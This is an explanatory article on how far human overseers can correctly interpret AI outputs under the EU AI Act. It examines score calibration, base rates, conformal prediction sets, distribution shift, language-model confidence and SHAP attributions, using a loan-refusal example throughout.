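# Limits of overseers' ability to interpret AI outputs: what explanation tools and documentation can and cannot reveal

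## What overseers are required to interpret, and what a correct interpretation is

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, monitors the system while it is in use and has the power to accept, disregard or override its outputs. A bank may assign an overseer to a system that scores loan applicants, and a hospital may assign one to a system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. Oversight is worth little unless the overseer understands the system's outputs, and in the European Union that understanding is becoming a legal requirement. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in certain listed sensitive uses or regulated products. One of those rules is that overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly.

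A loan refusal illustrates what an overseer has to interpret. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank's automated system that turns down a 32-year-old applicant with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her current account. Suppose also that a bank employee has to confirm or override the refusal, and that his screen shows the word "refuse", a score of 0.38 next to an approval threshold of 0.50, a line ranking the low account balance first among the reasons, and a note that the system would have approved her with $14,000 in the account.

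Before acting on the output, the overseer has four questions to answer. The first is what the output means. A figure of 0.38 could be the probability that the applicant will repay, or a position on the bank's own scale. The second is how reliable the output is in this case, since a system with a good overall record can still do badly on uncommon kinds of applicants. The third is which of the applicant's details moved the score, and how. The fourth is what would have changed the output.

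Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The account balance may have lowered the score exactly as the screen shows, but the score may still be wrong about this applicant. The score may also be a sound estimate that rests on details the bank would be embarrassed to defend.

To interpret an output correctly is to draw from it only conclusions that hold for the system that produced it. An employee who reads the note about $14,000 will probably conclude that the applicant would also have got the loan with $20,000, because more savings ought to help. That is true for many models, but Günther and colleagues illustrate an exception with a random forest (a common type of model that combines many decision trees). The explanation points to a change that would reverse the decision, but a further step in the same direction brings the original decision back. The note would read the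 same under either kind of model, so the employee couldn't tell from it which kind the bank uses. Employees at two different banks could therefore reach the same conclusion about $20,000 by the same reasoning, and only one of them would be correct.

A correct interpretation is also different from a correct decision. An employee can read a score correctly, accept the refusal, and turn away someone who would have repaid every instalment. He can also misread the score and override a bad refusal by luck. "Nothing here shows whether this score is reliable for her" is a correct interpretation too, and sometimes the only one the evidence supports. Under this definition alone, an overseer who concludes nothing makes no mistakes, so the four questions specify which conclusions he needs to do the job.

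### The wording of Article 14

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so the bank's system falls under the strict rules. Having an employee check each refusal does not exempt it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) states that there is no exemption for systems with a human in the loop. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way and adds that human oversight is a condition of complying with the rules for high-risk systems.

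Article 14(4)(c) sets the rule on interpretation. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Nearly every word of the provision affects how much it requires.

Under Article 14, the system "shall be provided to the deployer in such a way that" overseers can do five things, the third of which is to interpret the output. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority in a professional capacity. The duty therefore falls on the provider and concerns the condition in which the system is supplied. Article 14 does not require the bank employee to interpret the output correctly.

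Overseers must be "enabled" to interpret outputs correctly, which is a capability and therefore harder to observe than a result. On the plain wording, one misread score does not prove that the provider broke the rule, and a year without one could reflect easy cases rather than compliance. Assessing compliance would mean finding out whether overseers could read outputs correctly with the material they had.

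Overseers must be enabled "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(3) partly clarifies this phrase by tying oversight measures to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system whose refusals take effect unless someone intervenes presumably calls for more support than one that only sorts files for a clerk who reads each in full, but the article doesn't specify how much more.

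Point (c) requires that overseers be enabled "to correctly interpret" the system's "output". The article does not define "correctly", but the word would add nothing if it meant "to the overseer's own satisfaction". The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output. Point (c) does not require anyone to understand how a neural network works. Understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations falls under point (a).

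Finally, overseers interpret "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". As "for example" indicates, tools are only one example of what can help. "Available" could mean available with this system, in which case a provider that supplies no tools leaves the overseer nothing to take into account. It could also mean available in the field at large, and the provider would then have to consider methods that others have developed.

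The Commission's 2021 proposal was firmer. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, a worksheet that applied the proposal to a system for identifying at-risk students, reproduces the older wording, so the two versions can be compared.

| | Proposal of 2021 | Text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification of the whole list | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
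| Understanding the system, point (a) | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| Interpreting the output, point (c) | "in particular the characteristics of the system and the interpretation tools and methods available" | "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available" |

The drafters loosened all three phrases. Only the change in point (c) has technical consequences, because it removed the system's characteristics from the list of things to take into account. Whether a given conclusion holds depends on those characteristics. The note about $14,000 supports the conclusion about $20,000 only if the model behaves regularly around that point, and that regularity is a characteristic of the system. The phrase "for example" leaves room for considering such characteristics, and Article 13 still requires providers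 to describe them to deployers, but the provision on interpretation now mentions only tools.

The neighbouring points of the list depend on correct interpretation. Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. Point (d) requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and point (e) that the overseer be able to stop the system. An overseer who cannot interpret an output has no better grounds for overriding it than for accepting it. Where a system identifies people remotely by their biometric features, Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify the identification separately before the deployer acts on it, except where Union or national law considers this disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

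### How the duty divides between provider and deployer

Three articles divide the duties between provider and deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the oversight measures, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. Article 14 requires the provider to deliver a system that enables the individual overseer to carry out oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26*, as displayed in May 2026, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

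An organisation can hold both roles. Data Protection Report points out that a bank that puts its own name and trade mark on another provider's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The bank must then give its staff interpretable output as well as training.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (XAI is short for explainable AI), analyse a tool under development for the coordinators of an intensive care unit, who must decide which patients can move to another ward when beds run out. A neural network trained on patient data from 2017 to 2024 predicts each patient's remaining length of stay, probability of dying and probability of readmission, but it does not recommend whom to move. The engineers correspond to the provider, the hospital's management to the deployer, and the clinicians to the "natural persons" who oversee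 the system. Most of these clinicians know little about machine learning, and some of those who use the predictions are assistant doctors without long experience of such decisions. The researchers single out one error, in which the tool predicts a short stay for a patient who is in fact very sick. The clinician then has to recognise that the prediction should be given no weight.

Yet the Act, as Hummel and colleagues observe, mainly regulates providers and deployers and does not directly address the needs of end-users. It requires others to enable, train and support the clinician, so her understanding depends on the hospital and the provider. Article 26(1) requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) lets it decide how to organise its own resources to implement the provider's oversight measures. The hospital can train its staff to read the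 predictions only as well as it understands them itself, and for a purchased system most of that understanding has to come from the provider. If the provider does not disclose that predictions are poor for a certain group of patients, a competent and well-trained clinician can follow every instruction and still draw a wrong conclusion. Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

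The refused applicant has a separate right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 86*), a person whom such a decision significantly affects, in her view adversely, can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, the Commission's first proposal had no such right, and the negotiations added it. Data protection law contains a related right, for which Günther and colleagues cite the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22): the General Data Protection Regulation requires some form of explanation when a decision is solely automated. These explanations reach the applicant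 after the decision, and the European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that they must let people challenge the outcome effectively. The overseer needs to understand the system's output earlier, while the outcome can still change without a challenge.

### Does the Act require explanation tools?

The line on the employee's screen that ranks the account balance first is a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after developers have built the model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. Because the procedure is separate from the model, its account can differ from what the model did. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

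A bank employee expects a low balance to count against an applicant, so an explanation that lists it first will convince him even if the balance hardly affected the score. If an oddity in the data had affected the score instead, the faithful explanation would look to him like a malfunction. Hummel and colleagues want explanations for their clinicians to be comprehensible, plausible and correct, and they propose to measure faithfulness, among other properties, when they choose a method. Measuring it at that stage is sensible because a clinician can judge whether an explanation is plausible but can't check its faithfulness by looking at it.

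Lawyers and engineers disagree on whether the Act obliges providers to supply tools of this kind or only enough information for the overseer to interpret the output. The case for tools has support in the text. Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools"; Article 13(3)(d) refers to technical measures that facilitate interpretation; and Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, connects explanation techniques to each of the Article 13 provisions and treats them as a direct source of the required information. The practical argument for tools is probably better. A provider writes the instructions for use before an applicant applies, so they can describe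 how the score behaves in general but not why she was refused. If the model is too complex to read, only a procedure run on her case can show what produced the output and what would have changed it.

Those who think information is enough can point to qualifications in the same articles. The provider's duties to describe explanatory capabilities and to supply information for interpreting the output hold only "where applicable", and Article 13(1) requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" without defining it. Hummel and colleagues report two analyses from 2023 that lean this way. Gyevnar and colleagues held that the transparency requirements are broad, not concrete engineering instructions, and that explanation methods contribute to transparency without being a complete solution. Panigutti and colleagues worked through the example of an AI system for supervising exams that had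 no explanation tools. An overseer of such a system can compare the alert with the recording and judge whether somebody cheated without knowing why the model raised the alert.

Explanation tools also face a technical objection. Günther and colleagues argue that popular explanation algorithms, when used on complex models, may justify none of the intuitive conclusions readers draw from them, and that the explanations give no sign of this. A provider that adds such an explanation may lead the overseer to draw more conclusions but get fewer of them right. Their remedy is an "explanation card", on which the provider supplements the explanation with the results of further tests and states which conclusions a reader may and may not draw. The provider, rather than the reader, is then responsible for knowing the method's limits. They suggest that such cards could help to meet Article 13, but leave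 it to future work to study whether readers make fewer mistakes with them.

As a general rule, the wording fits the second reading better. A legislator who wanted explanation tools in every high-risk system would probably not have written "for example" and "where applicable". But providers must still enable overseers to interpret the output correctly in the intended use. Where the overseer's task is to check the outcome against separate evidence, as with the exam recording, good information on what the output means and how often it is wrong may be enough. Where the task is to judge the grounds of a decision, for instance to see that a refusal does not rest on an error in the applicant's file, a provider that does not show the overseer those grounds will find it hard to argue that it has enabled correct interpretation. Providing an explanation tool does not prove compliance either, because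 explanations that are plausible but unfaithful lead overseers to misinterpret the output.

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in law, compliance, consulting and AI development between December 2024 and March 2025 about explainability under the Act. Several complained about a lack of guidance. One said that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Another said that common explanation tools such as SHAP, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, are too technical for most end-users. Others reported that companies lack the staff to use such tools properly. The most important practical concern was that companies facing vague requirements and fixed deadlines would produce "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Interviewees asked for explicit standards, rules adapted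 to each sector, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out ways of complying under safe conditions.

Eight interviews are weak evidence. The researchers contacted 50 people, partly through personal contacts, and those who accepted may be the ones with a grievance, though no new themes reportedly came up in the later interviews. In the interview guide's background note, the researchers told participants that explainability is considered essential to meeting the Act's requirements, and that Article 13 obliges providers to ensure that outputs are "explainable to relevant stakeholders". The article requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output. Participants who heard the stronger version were likely to talk about tools. The interviews are a useful record of how uncertain practitioners were in early 2025, but they cannot settle what the Act requires.

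### Dates, guidelines and the draft standard

None of these duties applies yet. Günther and colleagues summarise the new dates set by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act. The requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* and *Article 26* pages give the same dates for the provider's transparency duty and the deployer's duties, respectively. The bank's credit scoring belongs to the Annex III group. Hummel and colleagues place the hospital's tool there too, but found it unclear whether it also counts as a medical device.

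Guidance from the Commission could narrow the dispute over tools before then. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's plans for 2026, which included guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements in practice and others on the obligations of providers and deployers. The guidelines that the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) announced on 29 May 2026 in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are separate, and deal with the prior question of which systems count as high-risk. They help the bank establish that it needs an overseer, but not decide what should be on his screen.

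Technical standards will probably matter more to engineers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, authorities presume that the system of a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and opened a public enquiry until 7 October 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page.

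DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and makes only the table of contents free to read. Clause 5.6, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", has two parts, "output interpretation support for designated persons" and "training material for designated persons". The Act makes a similar division between what comes with the system and what prepares the people who oversee it. Other clauses cover the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and the instructions for use. There is a separate clause on testing for automation bias, but no heading under 5.6 mentions testing whether overseers interpret outputs correctly. The headings are not enough to establish whether a provider must supply an explanation tool, and the text may still change after the enquiry.

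## Scores, labels and confidence values: what the output itself says

The bank employee's screen shows a score of 0.38 and the word "refuse", both derived from a number he doesn't see. A classification model typically first computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed function then maps the logit to the range from 0 to 1. For a yes/no outcome, this is usually the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns a logit of −0.49 into 0.38. For more than two outcomes, the softmax function divides the exponential of each outcome's logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1.

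The results look like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they match how often things happen, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note of softmax in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Developers have to establish that match separately, by comparing scores with known outcomes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes one long-established method, Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on cases held back from training and replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b). If the bank's held-back cases gave a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the applicant's logit of −0.49 would give a score of 0.55 instead of 0.38. She would then pass a threshold of 0.50, although the model had computed the same logit for her. An employee can't interpret a score of 0.38 without knowing whether it comes from before or after this step.

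Each conversion also discards information. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so a case that fits none of the outcomes well can get the same probabilities as one that clearly fits one of them. If the bank sorts scores into risk bands and labels everything from 0.20 to 0.40 "high risk", applicants at 0.21 and 0.39 get the same label, but an applicant at 0.41 gets a different one. The yes/no label discards the most, because "refuse" covers both 0.02 and 0.49. An overseer who sees only the label can't tell which refusals were close to the cutoff, where a second look is most likely to change the outcome.

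The threshold is a choice about which errors to accept. The bank can lend to someone who defaults, or refuse someone who would have repaid. If a default costs it L and a lost good loan costs it G, approving an applicant with repayment probability p has the lower expected cost when p is greater than L / (L + G). A threshold of 0.50 is therefore right only if the two errors cost the same. If a default costs four times as much, the threshold should be 0.80, and the bank will refuse an applicant at 0.75. The label "refuse" therefore doesn't mean that the applicant will probably default. Hullman and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor may be right to follow up a skin lesion as if it were melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma would be much worse.

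### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

The meaning of a label also depends on how common the outcome is where the system is used. For example, a screening system might have 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have a condition) and 95% specificity (it leaves 95% of people without it unflagged). Two clinics each use this system to screen 10,000 people.

| | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
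|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 490 | 400 |
| All flags | 670 | 2,200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 82% |

In the clinic with few cases, the 5% error rate applies to 9,800 healthy people and produces more false flags than there are true ones. Nearly three in four flags there are wrong, so an overseer who reads a flag as "90% certain" greatly overestimates its reliability. The reliability of unflagged results also differs between the clinics. In the first, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged people have the condition (0.2%), compared with 200 of 7,800 in the second (2.6%).

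Providers often report sensitivity and specificity, which measure how often a system flags people known to have a condition and how often it clears people known not to have it. An overseer in a clinic who sees a flag needs the chance that this patient has the condition. To calculate it, she also needs the local base rate, which the deployer is usually better placed to know than the provider. The calculation also assumes that the system's error rates are the same in her clinic, which may not be true if, for instance, her patients come at an earlier stage, when the disease is harder to detect.

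### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues define this for a model that predicts a class Ŷ with confidence P̂, where Y is the true class:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Likewise, 38% of the applicants to whom the bank gives a score of 0.38 should repay.

With finite data, evaluators sort the cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

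ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, accₘ is the share of correct predictions in the bin, and confₘ is the average confidence in the bin. Zero is the best possible value.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. If 90% of a bank's customers repay, a system that scores everyone 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the employee tell them apart. Evaluators therefore also report the AUROC, a measure of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. The bank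 also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and no formula can supply that information. It therefore has the least evidence about exactly the scores its employee has to review.

Averages over all cases can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a system gives 1,000 people a score of 0.8, and 800 of them turn out positive, so the score is accurate overall. The 1,000 people include a group of 800, in which 85% are positive (680), and a group of 200, in which 60% are positive (120). For someone in the smaller group, 0.8 is an overestimate by 20 percentage points. Even if the overseer knows which group the person belongs to, she can't know about the overestimate unless somebody has measured calibration by group and given her the result.

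Recalibration can fairly easily correct an overall mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much more overconfident. Temperature scaling, a version of Platt scaling with a single parameter, corrected most of the overconfidence on the datasets they tried. Temperature scaling can't correct the problem in the example above if the model gives both groups the same raw scores, because it maps equal scores to equal probabilities.

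### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced, gives the overseer a set of possible answers and a guarantee of how often such sets contain the right one. A doctor looking at a photograph of a skin lesion would see "common mole or melanoma" instead of "common mole, 0.70".

Hullman and colleagues explain the usual procedure, which starts with cases the model has not trained on and whose correct answers are known. Suppose there are 99 photographs. For each one, the developers compute a score for how poorly the correct diagnosis fits, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave it. They sort the 99 scores and, for a 90% guarantee, take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

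The guarantee follows from how the values rank. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model generally produces larger sets.

But the argument treats the patient as a random draw. The 90% describes how the procedure performs over many draws of calibration cases and new patients, while the doctor has one patient, about whom she knows a good deal. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give exact guarantees for the individual case without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Specialists misread the guarantee too. Hullman and colleagues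 cite applied papers that present the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) illustrates the difference with a population of 95% white and 5% black patients. Prediction sets that include the correct diagnosis for 92% of the white patients but only 62% of the black patients still meet a 90% coverage guarantee. In the paper's experiment on images of seven skin conditions, the sets met the guarantee overall, but covered harmless nevi more often than guaranteed and every other condition, including melanoma, less often. Guaranteeing coverage for each group is possible but requires separate calibration data for each, which is hard to collect for rare conditions.

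Prediction sets are also less useful when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues show that a system can reach 90% coverage by giving one correct answer in 80% of cases, one wrong answer in 10% and both answers in 10%. It can also do so by giving both answers in 90% of cases and a single wrong answer in the other 10%. A bank employee who sees "will repay or will default" learns only that the prediction is uncertain. If he sees a single answer, it is not necessarily 90% likely to be right, because the guarantee applies to all prediction sets taken together.

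### Inputs that differ from the training data

Error rates, calibration and coverage are measured on past cases, and they hold for new cases only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, the score can be corrected. For example, if a score was calibrated where 20% of people had the condition and a clinic uses it where 2% do, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.02/0.98) / (0.20/0.80), or about 0.08, so a score of 0.50 should be read as roughly 0.075. This works only if the model's scores are distributed the same way in both places among people with the condition, and likewise among people without it. For prediction sets, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend reweighting the calibration cases to match the new frequencies. When they changed the mix of outcomes in a test set of tissue images without reweighting, the prediction sets contained the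 correct label less often than guaranteed.

No such formula exists when the inputs change. The model returns a number for any input in the right format, and that number can still indicate high confidence when the input is unusual. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to recognise tumours on tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others, where the coverage guarantee failed. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. The drop was far larger in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. They did so 80% to 98% of the time on data from the original source, but only 21% to 25% of the time on a demonstration sample from another hospital database,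 MIMIC-IV. The researchers chose the second dataset as a stress test, so the figures don't predict what happens when a hospital adopts such a model carefully, but they show that coverage can fall far below its target without any change in the form of the output.

The intensive care tool that Hummel and colleagues studied learned from data on past patients. If the hospital later changed its discharge policy, the predicted lengths of stay could become wrong for every patient without looking any different. The coordinators would have to compare the predictions with actual stays to notice the error.

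### How well language models' confidence tracks correctness

A language model that answers questions in free text can express confidence in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer, the confidence it states when a user asks for it, and signs such as hedging or refusing. They stress that one of these can be well calibrated while another is not. Overseers usually see only the text. Providers tell them little about calibration, since none of the nine recent model reports that the two researchers reviewed included a calibration result.

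Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is given the text before it, which is only indirectly related to whether an answer is true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed on four sets of questions and changed only the preceding text. The average token score for an answer was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it. With the original prompt, the scores were also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.757 instead of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the preceding text determined whether token scores or stated confidence ranked answers better. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the shift also appeared in larger models with up to 72 billion.

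Training also affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between answers, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that GPT-4 was also less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can therefore make its probabilities less useful to an overseer.

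Models' stated confidence tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on the difficulty of the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. The researchers could check these probabilities against official life tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an expected calibration error of 0.025. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, stated 80% confidence on average when the true probability was 53%. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability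 was 10%.

Newer models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25%. That alone doesn't show they were poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets 0.25. But a calibrated model's expected score is never worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does suggest poor calibration.

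The gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy remains large on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions and reports a calibration error based on stated confidence. Early models were right less than 10% of the time, with errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the most accurate entry scored 54.8% with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up scored 46.5% with an error of only 20. Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on ConfidenceBench, had an error of 46. The exam probably exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed.

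In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. The model then attempted them. The researchers excluded unclear and already solved problems, which left 87.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
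|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

Weighting the gap in each row by its number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The model solved 9 problems, while its stated probabilities implied about 54. The AUROC was 0.714, so the model still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. However, there were only nine successes, and selecting problems the model was optimistic about favours those it overrated. The model also gave these probabilities before attempting the problems, whereas an overseer usually sees a confidence value for a finished answer.

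It is safer to use stated confidence to decide which answers to check first than to read it as a probability. Reading "90%" as nine correct answers in ten requires evidence from the same model, on the same kind of task, with the same prompt. A deployer can collect this evidence by recording stated confidence alongside verified outcomes. But even the ranking may fail where it matters most. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

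### What a well-understood score leaves open

Suppose the 0.38 is a probability of repayment, someone has checked it on recent applicants like this one, and the employee knows why the bank set the threshold where it did. About 38 of 100 such applicants would repay. Even then, the score can't help the employee tell whether this applicant is one of the 38, because all 100 have the same score.

The employee may know something about the applicant that bears on the refusal. Perhaps she moved her savings to another bank last week, which would explain the $4,000 in her current account. If the low balance lowered her score, the transfer is a good reason to doubt the refusal. If the score was based on missed payments, the transfer may matter very little. An applicant could score 0.38 for either reason, so the employee has to know which details produced the score before he can judge how much his information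 matters.

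## Feature attributions: SHAP, LIME and heat maps

The employee's screen ranks the low account balance first based on a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. If the balance has the largest negative number, the employee who knows about the transferred savings will probably conclude that a higher balance would have raised the score considerably. Whether he is right depends on how the software calculated the number, because the common methods calculate different things.

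### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used of these methods. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

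The average output, or baseline, comes from a reference set of cases, often the training data. The software then considers every possible group of features, known as a coalition. For each coalition S, it keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S, lets the other features vary as they do in the reference set, and takes the model's average output, v(S). The marginal contribution of feature j is the amount by which this average changes when j joins the coalition. The SHAP value of j is a weighted average of its marginal contributions:

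Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions that don't contain j, and d is the number of features. If the applicant's details are revealed one at a time, the average output can change with each one. The weights make the SHAP value of her balance equal to the change when her balance is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

The SHAP values for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the baseline. If the bank's average score is 0.62 and the applicant's is 0.38, her values must add up to −0.24, for instance −0.15 for the balance, −0.05 for income and −0.04 for age.

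A very small model with two independent yes/no features, A and B, illustrates what SHAP values do and don't measure. Each feature is "yes" half the time, and the model outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise, so the baseline, or average output, is 0.25. When both are "yes", revealing one raises the average output to 0.5, and revealing the other raises it to 1. A feature adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so each gets the average, 0.375. The same calculation gives the values for the other cases.

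| A | B | Output | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B | Effect of changing only A | Effect of changing only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −1 | −1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | +1 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, changing either feature would lower the output by 1, but the two SHAP values can't both be 1 because they must add up to 0.75. In the bottom row, both SHAP values are negative, although changing either feature alone would do nothing. An overseer who reads a SHAP value as "how much the output would change if this feature were different" is wrong in every row.

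The values also depend on the reference set. If 90% of the people in it answer "yes" to each question, the baseline rises to 0.81 and each feature in the top row gets only 0.095. The model and the case haven't changed, and one "no" would still reduce the output to 0.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to divide a difference fairly, not to predict the effect of a change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, restates the classic result that, for a suitable choice of v and baseline, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: local accuracy (the sum rule), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (a feature's value doesn't fall when its marginal contributions grow). This makes Shapley values the right way to divide the difference if one wants those properties, but it doesn't establish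 whether the savings would have mattered, which is what the employee wants to know.

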